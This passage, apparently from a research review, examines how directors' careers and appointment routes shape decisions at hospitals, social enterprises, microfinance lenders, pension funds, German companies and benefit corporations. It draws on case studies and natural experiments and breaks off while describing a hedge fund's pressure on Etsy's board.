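The same split appears when the chief executive has a seat on the board. Kessler and Wygal (2024), in *Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay*, compared 1,744 American nonprofit hospitals from 2018 to 2022. Their comparison concerns the chief executive's role on the board, whatever that person's career. They controlled for other hospital characteristics and for county, which matters because prices and poverty differ so much from place to place.

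Hospitals whose chief executive sat on the board charged commercially insured patients more, had higher operating margins and paid their chief executives more. These associations were strong. The signs that these hospitals had better quality and provided less service to low-income patients were weaker.

A chief executive with a vote may well steer the hospital toward profit. Lewellen and colleagues found that chief executives' pay at nonprofit hospitals rose with profits but was unrelated to the quality of care or the amount of charity. But profits could also lead to the board seat, since a chief executive who has raised the hospital's margin may be able to bargain for one, much as successful chief executives bargain for friendlier boards. Kessler and Wygal think the harm from these seats probably outweighs the gain in quality, but they warn that their figures may not be causal effects.

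Most hospital boards track more than finances. According to the AHA's survey, 91 percent use measures of clinical quality and 89 percent use measures of patient safety. But a board can track quality and still reward its chief executive only for the margin. In a 2008 study that California Healthline summarized, Jeffrey Alexander and colleagues found that boards' practices sometimes did more for a hospital's engagement with its community than their composition did. Engagement was higher where the board judged the chief executive on community-related criteria and tied incentives to them. Boards that already cared about the community were presumably more likely to adopt such criteria, but a board can change a bonus plan more easily than its directors' professional backgrounds.

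## Social enterprises: what happens inside boards with mixed backgrounds

The studies of lenders, banks and hospitals compare who sits on a board with what the organization does, so they reveal little about how directors with different careers deal with each other. Some management researchers have studied this directly, mostly in work-integration enterprises, which employ people whom other firms turn away.

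These enterprises face a choice between mission and profit every day. An hour on the production line brings in revenue and gives a worker experience, while an hour with a social worker may help the same person find housing or write a CV but brings in no revenue. In France, Battilana and colleagues found that social workers and commercial staff opposed each other so strongly that they risked paralyzing their organizations. The board influences how often the two groups clash because it approves the sales targets and the budget for social workers, even though it doesn't set anyone's timetable.

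### Eight French enterprises

Pache, Battilana and Spencer (2018), in *Keeping an Eye on Two Goals*, compared eight work-integration enterprises in France to see whether the people governing each one, usually its directors and top managers, kept their attention on both its social and commercial goals. They classified each person as representing either a social welfare logic or a commercial one. Battilana and Pache's advice to practitioners distinguishes these two groups by career.

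Enterprises whose leaders came from a mix of business and charity backgrounds were more likely to attend to both mission and profit. They were also more likely to have governance crises, which so distracted the leaders that they neglected the goals they were fighting over. A board of former charity workers may avoid such fights because nobody argues for commercial goals, but it may also be slow to notice that the enterprise is running out of money.

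*Managing Attentional Challenges in Social Enterprises* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2019) reports that the mixed boards that avoided crises had a stable structure in which one group held most of the decision rights but took the other group's views into account. At least one director also worked to make sure the two groups understood each other.

A permanent majority may help a mixed board by settling which group controls it. Suppose a seven-seat board has four social directors and three commercial ones, and its bylaws don't reserve seats for either group. When a social director retires, control of the board depends on the replacement. Both groups then have a reason to fight over the appointment, and may treat an ordinary disagreement about a contract as part of that fight. If the bylaws instead reserve five seats for social directors and two for commercial ones, no vacancy can change which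 group is in control. But the commercial directors can never win a vote on their own, so their influence depends on whether the social directors listen, which an outsider can't tell just by counting seats.

*An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance* (Pache, Battilana and Spencer, 2023), the final version of the research, follows five enterprises with mixed boards over time. It puts less emphasis on which group has the majority and more on a "protective" structure, which guarantees seats to both sides and prevents sudden shifts between them. It also describes efforts to narrow the gap between directors from different backgrounds ("enculturation") and to keep the board and senior managers aligned ("bridging").

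All five boards in the final article were mixed, so it can't show whether mixed boards do better or worse than uniform ones. That comparison comes from the earlier papers, which cover only eight enterprises. Suppose five of the eight had mixed boards, and four of those five had crises while the other three enterprises had none. Even if crises were unrelated to directors' backgrounds, all four would fall on mixed boards about 7 percent of the time. Researchers doing case studies also often choose some enterprises that did well and some that did badly, and a sample chosen that way can't show how common crises are.

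Pache and colleagues also developed their explanation from the enterprises it explains, so other researchers need to test it elsewhere. Still, a handful of cases can disprove a sweeping claim, since even one mixed board that governs calmly for years shows that such boards don't have to break down. Following a board over time can also reveal the order of events, such as whether directors fell out before or after the enterprise lost money.

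Selection may also explain the link between mixed boards and attention to both goals. In *Navigating Institutional Plurality*, Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015) surveyed 70 social enterprises affiliated with the Schwab Foundation, which supports social entrepreneurs. Some followed a single logic in their governance, either social or commercial, while others combined the two or invented their own practices. Mair and colleagues speculate that some enterprises in the single-logic group are hybrids mainly for show. Such an enterprise might have a one-sided board and neglect one of its goals because it never cared much about that goal.

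### The chair as go-between

IDEES, a French temporary work agency for people who struggle to find jobs, is one enterprise whose mixed board coped. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay attribute much of this to the board's chair, Pierre Choux.

Choux often met directors individually between board meetings to discuss urgent matters and tell them how the enterprise was doing socially and commercially. He explained each group's views to the other and argued for both. The directors regularly had dinner together after meetings. Choux also invited senior managers to present strategic projects to the board, and met the executive team to go through the minutes. At Adecco Insertion, another temporary work enterprise, directors and managers attended events together to celebrate its successes.

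Some of these habits could prevent a crisis. A commercial director who learns in a private conversation that fewer workers are finding permanent jobs won't be caught off guard at the next meeting. If managers present their projects in person, a chief executive may also find it harder to keep plans from directors who might object.

But directors who already get along are more willing to have dinner together, so the dinners could be a result of the harmony as much as a cause. Choux may also have been an unusually skilled chair whose methods would work less well for someone else. It would help to know about enterprises that did all of this and still failed.

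In *The Tightrope of Hybridity*, Pache and Zicari discuss OpenAI's board, which failed to manage this conflict in 2023. In Pache's view, it had directors on both sides but nothing to stop one side from displacing the other. Pache also describes hybrids that alternate between priorities, concentrating on profit for a few years, often because of a crisis, and then returning to their mission. Pache thinks this can work but is not ideal. A researcher who studied only the commercial years could mistake a temporary shift for mission drift. If the same directors sat on the board throughout, their backgrounds wouldn't explain why it changed direction.

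### Two lenders and their loan officers

Choux was trying to bring together people whose careers had already shaped them. A hybrid can also try to keep two groups from forming, at least among its staff. In 2010, Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two Bolivian microfinance lenders, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, which hired very different people.

BancoSol hired both former social workers and former bankers. The social workers cared most about giving poor entrepreneurs access to loans, the bankers cared most about profiting from repayments and interest, and the two groups clashed. Los Andes hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them to be loan officers who cared about both. It also rewarded the combined work instead of rewarding social and commercial results separately, as Battilana recounts in a later essay. Los Andes managed to keep pursuing both goals.

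The comparison suggests that what an organization teaches people after hiring them can matter as much as what they did before. But Los Andes both hired people without earlier careers and trained them. Its decision to avoid experienced people suggests that its managers thought bankers' habits were hard to change through training. The two lenders may also have differed in other ways that affected their results.

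Battilana and Dorado studied staff, and a board would find it hard to copy Los Andes because organizations usually choose directors for their experience, and directors meet too rarely for months of training. A more realistic option may be to appoint people who already value both goals. Besharov found that such managers at an American natural foods chain eased conflicts between colleagues who cared mainly about social values and those who cared mainly about business. A former banker who has run a charity for fifteen years might play a similar role on a board.

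A large European cooperative bank trained its senior managers for several years and favored those committed to its values for promotion. One candidate told Battilana's team of seeing "many brilliant people fail" because they hadn't embraced the bank's values enough. Because the bank used both training and selection, it is hard to know whether it changed its managers' views or mainly promoted those who already agreed with it.

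### When differences coincide

Directors also differ in age, sex and who appointed them. When several of these differences divide a board into the same groups, a split can form that researchers call a "faultline". The table shows two imaginary boards with eight directors each.

| Directors | Board A | Board B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bankers whom investors appointed | 4 | 2 |
| Bankers whom a charity appointed | 0 | 2 |
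| Social workers whom investors appointed | 0 | 2 |
| Social workers whom a charity appointed | 4 | 2 |

On both Board A and Board B, half the directors are bankers and half are social workers, and investors appointed half of the directors while the charity appointed the rest. A regression that used only these shares would treat the boards as identical. But on Board A, investors appointed all the bankers and the charity appointed all the social workers, so any dispute is likely to divide the same two groups. On Board B, investors and the charity each appointed half of the bankers and half of the social workers, so each banker was appointed by the same side as half of the social workers.

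Crucke and Knockaert (2016), in *When Stakeholder Representation Leads to Faultlines*, found that social enterprises can create strong faultlines in their boards by giving stakeholder groups their own directors, which many people consider good ethical practice. These faultlines weaken the board's ability to give advice and take part in strategic decisions. Dutch pension funds have a similar problem, because their directors are often delegates of interest groups. Veltrop, Hermes and colleagues (2015), in *A Tale of Two Factions*, studied 318 of these boards and found that demographic differences between the factions could hurt the board's performance.

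A faultline can also reduce the influence of a single newcomer. Vlerick Business School's *Diverse boards with misaligned skills hurt business performance* reports that minority directors find it particularly hard to affect decisions when their professional experience also sets them apart. A social worker who is the only woman on a board of male bankers may therefore have less influence than a male social worker on the same board. This is one reason the same career may predict different things on different boards.

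Faultlines also make it harder to tell which difference between directors matters. On Board A, nobody could tell whether the bankers voted together because of their training or because investors had appointed them. The same problem arose with employee representatives in the survey of Swedish directors.

### Italian boards after the financial crisis

Case studies can't estimate how much a board's mix matters on average. Ramus, La Cara and colleagues (2018), in *Social or Commercial?*, tried to estimate this with a survey of Italian work-integration enterprises. After the 2008 financial crisis, more people needed these enterprises' help while their customers demanded lower costs. Of the 704 enterprises surveyed, 139 gave usable answers.

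Each enterprise's general director, who manages both its social and commercial work, reported which new products, working methods and partnerships it had adopted between 2010 and 2012. The director then rated, from 1 to 7, how much each type had affected social and commercial performance. The outcome is the average social rating minus the average commercial rating. An enterprise that averaged 4 for social and 3 for commercial performance would score +1.

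Ramus and colleagues described each board by taking the percentage of directors who worked only in social occupations, such as psychology or social work, and subtracting the percentage who worked only in business occupations, such as finance or production. The average was −35, so directors from business outnumbered those from social occupations on average, even though the enterprises had a social mission.

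Enterprises whose boards had relatively more social directors tended to have innovations that favored social performance, but the difference was tiny. If a seven-member board replaced one businessperson with a social worker, its board composition score would rise by about 29 points. The estimated effect per point rounds to 0.00, so those 29 points would shift the innovation score by less than 0.15. Innovation scores could range from −6 to 6, and enterprises typically differed from the average by about 0.7.

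Pressure from outsiders, such as customers and public bodies, explained more of the variation in innovation scores than the board's mix did. The control variables alone accounted for 4 percent. Adding the board's mix raised this to 7 percent, while adding the balance of outside pressure instead raised it to 12 percent. The board's mix was statistically significant at the 5 percent level only when the analysis also included outside pressure and the general director's career. Whether the general director had previously worked for a company or a nonprofit made no clear difference.

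Even the small effect of the board is uncertain, because each enterprise's general director supplied all of its figures. A director who thinks of the enterprise as mainly social may describe its board, supporters and innovations in ways that fit that view. Enterprises that already planned to expand their social work may also have recruited more social workers as directors. The data cover only a period of crisis, so they can't show whether boards matter more in turbulent times than in calm ones.

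The board score also hides the kind of mix that worries Pache and colleagues. A board that is half accountants and half psychologists scores zero. So does a board on which every director does both social and commercial work, because neither percentage counts such people. Only the first board has two obvious groups that it could split into.

Ramus and colleagues suggest that an enterprise facing strong commercial pressure could appoint more social directors to counterbalance it. They also warn, citing Crucke and Knockaert, that this could create enough tension to break the organization. An enterprise could avoid some of that tension by choosing directors who share its customers' or funders' priorities, but then nobody on the board would resist the outside pressure. It may therefore have to decide whether it is more at risk of being paralyzed by conflict or of drifting unopposed toward those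 priorities.

### Knowledge that directors share

A survey in Flanders, Belgium, suggests that boards benefit more from their members' knowledge when the members work as a team. *Stakeholder Knowledge and Behavioral Integration in Boards of Social Enterprises* analyzed 182 social enterprises, using a 2014 survey sent to the chief executives of all 812 in the region. Boards whose directors knew more about groups such as customers, funders and the people the enterprise served gave more advice and did more strategic work. This relationship was stronger where directors exchanged information and acted together. Teamwork did not bring the same benefit where directors knew little about these groups.

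Enterprises with more active boards hired more disadvantaged people, according to their chief executives, but had no clear financial advantage. Active boards might help the mission more than the business. But chief executives rated both the board's work and the enterprise's hiring, and an optimistic one could easily have rated both highly. The financial figures came from official accounts, so optimism couldn't have created a similar correlation between board activity and financial performance.

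The survey measured directors' knowledge, and their careers are only a rough guide to what they know. A banker who has volunteered in a homeless shelter for ten years may know more about homeless workers than a retired employment ministry official does.

### Giving up one of two goals

In *The Dehybridization of Social Enterprises*, Plesa (2022) proposes that an organization with two conflicting goals can survive but follow fewer logics than before, either through gradual mission drift or by deliberate decision. Earlier theory mostly assumed that such an organization would either keep managing the conflict or close. Under Plesa's definition, a work-integration enterprise that became an ordinary cleaning company would count as dehybridized, and so would one that stopped selling anything and lived on grants.

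Plesa studied the role of governance, including how varied boards were, using data from 2006 to 2020 on 33,350 community interest companies, which are British companies legally committed to benefiting a community. A dataset that large can include enterprises that quietly gave up a goal, which researchers looking for interesting cases might miss. But a measure of how varied a board is doesn't show which side is stronger. A board with six bankers and one social worker is as varied as one with those numbers reversed, but the two would probably give up different goals if they gave one up.

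*Breaking with the past* (Bruneel and colleagues, 2020) examines four social enterprises that changed their boards under pressure to become more commercial and professional. It suggests that a board needs a radical change in membership to govern both the social and commercial logics, and that the enterprise should also attend to its bylaws, because a dominant group can otherwise keep control of decisions. This makes sense, since one new director rarely changes the result of a vote when most of the board already agrees.

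Their advice seems to conflict with that of Pache and colleagues, who want to protect boards from sudden shifts. An enterprise could follow both by overhauling its board once and then writing the new balance into its bylaws. The overhaul would still be risky, since the existing directors would have to vote to give up control.

A board can also notice that it is neglecting a goal and change course without replacing anyone. In *Bowing before Dual Gods*, Smith and Besharov studied the first ten years of Digital Divide Data, a social enterprise founded in Cambodia that hires disadvantaged people to do information technology work. They describe "guardrails" for each goal, made up of formal structures, leaders' expertise and relationships with outside groups. In 2005, for example, the enterprise set separate three-year goals for its mission and its business, including developing 400 young leaders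 with technology skills and covering its business costs with revenue from clients.

The enterprise also counted how many disadvantaged people it hired and promoted and how many left for other jobs, and it employed a full-time director for its social mission. Board members once realized from these figures that the enterprise had missed its social goals, and they renewed their focus on them. Directors from charities might have noticed the problem without the figures, or they might have assumed that an enterprise founded to help people was doing so.

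## Natural experiments: changing who decides and watching what follows

Suppose a nonprofit hospital appoints a banker to its board and then closes its free clinic. Researchers can't observe what the board would have done with a nurse in the banker's seat. They can compare the hospital with others that didn't appoint a banker, but some of those may have passed over bankers because they had no plans to cut costs.

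Choosing directors at random would solve this problem. If 200 hospitals each had a vacancy and a coin toss decided whether a banker or a nurse filled it, the hospitals that already planned to close clinics would be split roughly equally between the two groups. Any large difference in closures afterward would probably come from the directors. No hospital chooses directors this way, but laws, retirements and shortages of candidates sometimes change who sits on a board, or who runs an organization, for reasons that have little to do with its plans. Economists call such events natural experiments, and selection effects explain less of their results than they do of an ordinary correlation.

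A natural experiment can still mislead if the outside event also affects the organization in ways other than by changing its directors, or if it changes several things about the directors at once.

### When bankers were in short supply

In the late 1970s, American commercial banks began taking bigger risks, many of which did not pay off, and bank failures rose sharply over the next decade. Fewer bankers were available or suitable for company boards, so companies that filled seats between 1976 and 1985 chose fewer of them. Directors often stay for a decade or more, so a company that happened to have many vacancies in those years was likely to have fewer bankers on its board long afterward.

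In *Financial expertise of directors* (2008), Güner, Malmendier and Tate used this accident to study how bankers affect companies' decisions. They measured how much a company's investment depends on its own cash, using 282 large American companies outside finance from 1988 to 2001. A company that borrows easily can build a factory in a bad year, while one that can't borrow easily has to wait for the money to come in.

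In a 2007 draft, Güner and colleagues estimate that a typical company without financial experts on its board invested 36 cents more for each extra dollar of cash it generated. With a commercial banker on the board, the figure was about 12 cents lower. They also used the number of current directors who had joined between 1976 and 1985 as an instrumental variable for the number of bankers. By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of bankers cut the figure from 41 cents to 11. This estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the loose 10 percent level.

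To check whether the instrument was just picking out companies with long-serving directors, Güner and colleagues repeated the test with directors who had joined between 1966 and 1975, before the banking crisis. These directors did not produce the same result, as they should have if long service explained it. The basic pattern also remained when the researchers left out each banker's first two years on the board, when the company's existing plans to borrow would matter most.

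The easier borrowing may have served the banks better than the companies' shareholders. Companies with a commercial banker on the board took out loans about $347 million larger than those of similar companies without one. Among companies that already had good access to credit, the estimated increase was $911 million when the director's own bank was one of the lenders. Among companies short of credit, it was only $213 million. The companies with good access that borrowed from a director's bank later earned lower returns than was typical in their industries, but they didn't become more likely to default.

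This evidence on whose interests the loans served is weaker than the evidence on investment. Güner and colleagues didn't apply the banking-crisis instrument to loan size, and the link between bankers and bigger loans was no longer statistically clear when they compared each company only with itself over time. A company that planned to borrow heavily may have invited its banker onto the board for that reason. Güner and colleagues also found that companies with investment bankers on their boards made worse acquisitions, but they didn't use an instrument for that result either.

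Other directors with financial expertise, such as finance professors and finance executives from other companies, had no measurable effect on investment or loans. This suggests that a director's current employer matters more than their training. Güner and colleagues stopped counting retired bankers as bankers unless they kept a seat on their bank's board, because the conflict of interest should have ended with the job. The bankers in the study therefore had both a banking career and a current tie to a bank, so the effect of the career alone can't be isolated.

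A microfinance lender that wants a banker on its board could apply this distinction by asking whether the candidate's bank also lends to it. If the pattern carries over, the bank will lend most readily when the microfinance lender has safe, established customers, and may offer little extra when the microfinance lender wants to reach poorer ones. It may not carry over, because the companies in the sample were large, mature and profit-seeking. Güner and colleagues also studied a conflict between shareholders and creditors, and a nonprofit lender has no shareholders.

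### Seats that the law fixed decades ago

Texas law set the makeup of the state teachers' pension board in 1974, long before private equity became an important investment for such funds. Lawmakers therefore could not have chosen the mix of trustees (a pension fund's directors) to suit the board's later private equity deals. *Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2018) used rules of this kind to study how trustees affect investment returns.

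Private equity funds collect money from investors and use it to buy companies, property or stakes in start-ups. Each investment has a clear starting date, so Andonov and colleagues could match it to the trustees who sat on the board that year. In slides presented in 2019, they describe a sample of 212 American public pension funds and 13,559 investments between 1990 and 2011. The table gives the estimated change in the annual return, after fees, when a group's share of the board rises by ten percentage points, or one seat on a ten-member board.

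| Type of trustee | Change in annual return |
| --- | --- |
| Government officials whom other officials appoint | −0.91 percentage points |
| Government officials who sit on the board because of their office, such as a state treasurer | −0.52 percentage points |
| Plan members, such as teachers, whom other members elect | −0.2 to −0.4 percentage points |

The pattern is unlikely to have arisen because legislatures changed the boards in response to poor returns. Only 37 of the 212 funds changed their boards' makeup during the period, and the results hold without those funds. The results also hold in comparisons between funds in the same state, according to the 2016 draft by Andonov and colleagues.

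The main weakness is that lawmakers didn't assign the seats at random. A law from 1974 can't be a response to returns in 2004, but the legislators who gave politicians many seats may also have given the fund a small staff or a tight budget, which could reduce returns for decades. Comparing a fund's returns before and after its board changed would help with this. Andonov and colleagues report that returns did change when the board did, but few boards changed, and some may have changed because the fund's investments were doing badly.

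To test whether the officials' poor results came from a lack of financial knowledge, Andonov and colleagues collected biographies of 1,185 trustees from the largest funds. Trustees' relevant experience was associated with higher returns, and the inexperience of elected plan members explained most or all of their boards' weaker results. Elected members are often public servants with little reason to know about private equity. In May 2014, for example, the Illinois teachers' pension board voted to put up to $20 million into a venture capital fund on a motion by a school band director.

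But inexperience did not explain the shortfall at boards with many government officials, who had moderate financial experience. These boards favored private equity funds that were based in their own state, were small or had few other investors. Such choices explained roughly half of the shortfall. Returns were also lower where politicians on the board had received more campaign money from the finance industry. For a $10 billion pension fund, an extra $100,000 in contributions was associated with an annual return 0.24 percentage points lower.

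A résumé can't show what a director stands to gain from a decision. Paul Silvester, a former Connecticut state treasurer, is an extreme example. He looked well qualified to oversee a pension fund, with a finance degree, an MBA and experience in investment banking, but he took bribes to steer pension money to certain private equity funds. In 1998, Connecticut's pension funds invested $27.5 million in one fund connected to the scheme and got back eight cents on the dollar.

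A pension trustee who backs a local start-up fund may be giving up some return to create jobs in the state, much as a director of a hybrid such as a community bank may accept a lower return to lend in a poor neighborhood. The trustee's choice departs from the fund's mission, which is to pay pensions at a reasonable cost to taxpayers, whereas lending in the neighborhood could be the bank's mission. Lower returns at a hybrid with many public officials on its board could therefore reflect its mission, and a researcher would have to check whether anyone in the neighborhood benefited. In the pension data, local investments only partly explained the lower returns of boards with many public officials, since those boards did worse even when these investments were excluded.

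The study provides more evidence about the effect of how trustees get their seats than about the effect of their careers. Officials appointed by other officials and officials who sit on a board because of their office all come from government, but the estimated effect of the first group is nearly twice as large. To predict how a former politician will behave on a hospital's board, it probably helps to know who put them on it.

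### A third of the seats for workers

German companies often have two boards. An executive board runs the business, while a supervisory board appoints the executives, sets their pay and approves major decisions. Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers at least a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform then ended this rule for new corporations with fewer than about 500 employees, but existing corporations had to keep their worker directors.

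A corporation founded in July 1994, before the reform, had to have worker directors, while a similar one founded that September didn't. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) combined workers' social security records with companies' accounts to compare wages at stock corporations founded in the two years before the reform and in the two years after.

A company's age may affect what it pays, so Jäger and colleagues also compared older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules the reform did not change. For example, if older stock corporations paid 3 percent more than younger ones, and older limited liability companies paid 2 percent more than younger ones, worker directors could account for only the remaining 1 percentage point. Economists call this method "difference-in-differences." The researchers also checked whether founders had hurried or delayed their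 paperwork to get the rules they preferred, and found no sign of it.

Worker directors hardly changed wages. Estimates of the increase ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 percent, none clearly different from zero, and the main comparisons ruled out an increase of more than 4 percent. Pay within the companies was no more equal, and workers' share of the value their company produced was not clearly different.

Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors had more buildings and equipment, and that their value added per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher. If anything, this is the opposite of what critics of worker directors have long predicted, which is that investors would put less money into companies where workers could later claim the proceeds.

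Swedish employee representatives strongly favored workers over shareholders when researchers asked them about a hypothetical case, and German worker directors may well feel the same way. But with a third of the seats they can't win a vote on their own, and in practice most supervisory boards decide unanimously. In their overview, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) suggest two further reasons for the small effects. Many European companies already consult their workers informally, and unions and labor laws may already deal with the problems that board seats would otherwise address.

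A larger share of seats might have a larger effect, since Gorton and Schmid found higher payrolls where workers held half the seats. However, the law gives workers half the seats only at companies with more than 2,000 employees, and a board can influence how many people its company employs. The comparison around the 1994 reform is more reliable because a company's founding date can't change after the fact, but it can't show what a majority would do.

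Newer studies from other countries mostly agree with the German one. Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation in 1991, and Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found small increases in wages and larger ones in productivity. Finnish companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, which often means sharing information instead of voting. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke found similar results at large French companies, which got worker directors in 2015, even though relations between employers and workers are generally worse in France. Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy looked at ten major reforms across Europe and found no clear effect on national wage growth, but national data are too noisy to rule out a modest one.

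The reform's main weakness as evidence about directors' careers is that it also changed who elects directors. Most worker directors are employees without management jobs, and their colleagues elect them, so a large effect on wages could have come from either their experience as workers or their dependence on colleagues' votes. But the effect was not large, so neither did much for wages while worker directors were in the minority, unless the two canceled each other out.

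Reserving a third of a social enterprise's board for the people it serves may therefore neither redirect much money to them nor scare off investment. But a poor borrower has no union and little legal protection compared with a German worker, so a seat on a microfinance lender's board could make more difference. It could also make less if the borrower's representative lacks the training and contacts that German unions provide. The Finnish results suggest that such directors may be most useful for the information they give the board, which a minority can provide as well as a majority.

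### Chief executives with business degrees

A board's most important decision is often whom to hire as chief executive. Acemoglu, He and le Maire (*Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, 2025) studied what happens to workers' pay when a company hires its first chief executive with a degree from a business school. Their result is about managers, but we can also learn something about directors from their method.

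They compared companies that made this change with companies whose chief executives never had business degrees. The US sample included about 9,900 listed companies, of which about 1,300 appointed their first chief executive with a business degree during the study. In Denmark, 2,366 companies did so, many of them private. Pay moved in parallel in the two groups before the change. The table shows how far the groups had diverged five years after it, including estimates from the 2023 draft by Acemoglu and colleagues.

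| | United States | Denmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker earnings, all changes | About 6% lower | About 3% lower |
| Worker earnings, changes after a chief executive retired (in Denmark, retired or died) | 5.2% lower | 3% lower |
| Workers' share of the value their company produced, all changes | 5 percentage points lower | 3 percentage points lower |
| Return on assets, all changes | About 1.5 percentage points higher | About 1.5 percentage points higher |

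On average, workers' pay in dollars or kroner rose more slowly under the business graduates than elsewhere. Sales, investment and employment did not grow faster, so the higher profits seem to have come mainly from the slower growth in pay. In the United States, the companies also paid out more to shareholders.

Acemoglu and colleagues then looked at how companies shared gains with their workers. A Danish company that sells pumps to Germany will earn more if German demand for pumps rises, whoever is in charge. When such a change raised value added per worker by 10 percent, companies led by people without business degrees raised wages by 1.7 percent, while those led by business graduates didn't raise them. When export demand fell, the two types of company behaved alike.

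A company might choose a business graduate as chief executive because it already intends to hold down wages. Studying only appointments that follow a retirement reduces this problem, because a retirement is less likely to be part of such a plan. A retirement influences when a company needs a new chief executive, but the board still chooses who it will be.

To deal with this, Acemoglu and colleagues used the board's makeup as an instrumental variable. Suppose the chief executives of two similar companies retire in the same year. At one company, six of the eight outside directors went to business school, and at the other only one did. The first company is much more likely to choose a business graduate as its next chief executive. If the directors' education affects wages only through that choice, a later difference in wages between the companies must come from the new chief executive. The estimates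 were similar to those in the table and barely changed when the researchers used the board's makeup from five years before the retirement.

This assumption may not hold, because directors with business degrees may also tell the new chief executive to cut costs, or offer a bonus for doing so. Acemoglu and colleagues respond that firms with more business graduates on their boards did not have different wage trends before the retirement. That is reassuring about ordinary years, but a board is likely to set new goals when the chief executive changes. If directors did set them, the estimate attributes some of the board's influence to the chief executive.

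This objection does little to weaken the case that directors' backgrounds matter, because their education would still affect wages, partly through the person they hired and partly through what they asked that person to do. A more serious worry is that directors' education isn't random either. Larger companies have more business graduates on their boards, and although the results hold after adjusting for size, some companies may have spent years recruiting both directors and executives who shared a certain view of workers. The strong link between the board's education and its choice of chief executive would then be real and useful for prediction, but replacing a few directors might not change the choice.

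The German and American results are fairly consistent, and they suggest that a director's background may matter more in the rare votes on who will run the organization than in all the ordinary votes in between. In Germany, worker directors with a third of the seats probably had little chance of installing a chief executive of their choice, and wages hardly changed. At the American companies, boards with many business graduates tended to hire another as chief executive, and wages grew more slowly.

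The evidence is less clear on whether business school changes people or attracts people who already think this way. Danish chief executives with economics degrees did not have the same effect on wages, so an interest in money and markets is probably not enough to explain the effect. Earnings fell 3.6 percent behind under Danish chief executives who had graduated from business school after 1980, when the schools were putting more emphasis on shareholders' returns, and 1.1 percent behind under earlier graduates. But the students who chose business school may also have changed over those years.

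These results may not carry over directly to hybrids. Microfinance lenders led by business graduates made smaller loans and had lower costs, which looks good for the mission, although that study's evidence on cause and effect was weak. Business graduates might be good at cutting costs in both settings, with the savings going to whoever has the strongest claim on them. That is usually the shareholders at a listed company, but it could be the next poor client at a nonprofit lender, which has no shareholders. A public benefit corporation has both shareholders and a mission, so its result could resemble either.

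The warning applies most directly to work-integration enterprises, because they exist to help their workers. An enterprise that hires a business graduate to improve its finances may succeed by holding down those workers' pay. Its accounts would look healthier, and a board that looked only at the number of people employed wouldn't notice the change, since employment didn't fall in the companies that Acemoglu and colleagues studied.

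A board that regrets such an appointment may also find its effects hard to reverse. When American companies went back to a chief executive without a business degree, workers' share of the value recovered somewhat but their earnings did not. In Denmark, neither recovered. These companies were often in trouble by then, so they may have had little to share. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest that the new chief executives often kept their predecessors' priorities, and that some of the damage to relations with workers may have been permanent.

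## Benefit corporations: when owners disagree with a mission-minded board

Nobody has found a comparable natural experiment among public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. Even basic statistics on their boards are scarce. More than 5,500 companies have used Delaware's version of the form, according to B Lab's *Public Benefit Corporation Governance Guide*, but nearly all are private. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) found 19 that had ever traded on a stock market, excluding shell companies.

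### Boards that look like any other

Dammann matched each of the 19 benefit corporations with 20 ordinary listed companies of similar size from the same state. The benefit corporations had 9.8 directors on average and the ordinary companies 9.3, and the average director in both groups was about 60 years old. Dammann concluded that the two sets of directors were remarkably similar. But the data covered directors' degrees, such as MBAs and doctorates, and not their occupations, so they don't show whether benefit corporations appoint more charity managers or fewer bankers.

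The comparison could also have missed a sizable difference because it included board data for only 17 benefit corporations. If the share of directors from finance typically varies by 20 percentage points from one board to another, benefit corporations would have to differ from other companies by about ten points, or one director on a ten-member board, for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

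There is more data on certified B Corps, which are companies that score at least 80 points on a social and environmental assessment by the nonprofit B Lab. They don't have to be public benefit corporations legally. In *Durability of the B Corp Certification*, Steiner, Faifman and colleagues (2025) studied 7,598 companies that earned the certification between 2007 and 2022. Of these, 1,849 (24 percent) later gave it up or lost it. Younger companies were more likely to leave, and most companies that left remained in business.

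Researchers have tried to explain these departures, but apparently not by looking at directors' careers. Peprah and Baker, in *An Exploratory Analysis of B-Corp Decertification Patterns*, ask whether companies choose to leave or fail to reach 80 points, and a dissertation by Cao emphasizes companies' identity and reputation. *Gender Inclusiveness and Female Representation on the Board of Directors* (2023) covers boards, but it examines whether Italian benefit companies appoint more women. So there is no statistical evidence on whether a board of financiers is more likely than a board of activists to drop a company's social-purpose status, only a few well-documented conflicts.

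### A rival predictor

Who has the power to appoint directors might predict a board's decisions better than the directors' backgrounds do. The strongest version of this claim is that background matters only while the owners tolerate the board. Shareholders elect the directors, and in a Delaware company they can usually also remove them without giving a reason, unless the directors serve staggered terms. Directors' careers still seem to have plenty of room to matter, because American law gives the board nearly all the formal power to decide how to run the company, as Yosifon (2026) points out.

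A company can use its charter to protect a mission-minded board. Dammann counted six kinds of provision that shield directors from shareholders, such as electing only some directors each year. Benefit corporations had an average of 5.06 of the six, and ordinary companies had 5.00, so benefit corporations had not added notably more protection. However, nine of the 19 benefit corporations had shares with unequal votes, which often let founders keep control after selling most of the company and protect the mission for as long as they care about it.

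### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corp but legally an ordinary corporation, so its directors answered to shareholders. By the spring of 2017 its shares had fallen 65 percent since the company's 2015 public offering, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Investors Love Etsy's CEO. The Artists Aren't So Sure* (2018). Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2 percent of the company, wrote to the board in March to complain about costs. On May 2 it publicly asked Etsy to consider a sale and to separate the roles of chair and chief executive, according to Reuters' *Etsy Might Sell Itself If a Hedge Fund Has Its Way* (2017).

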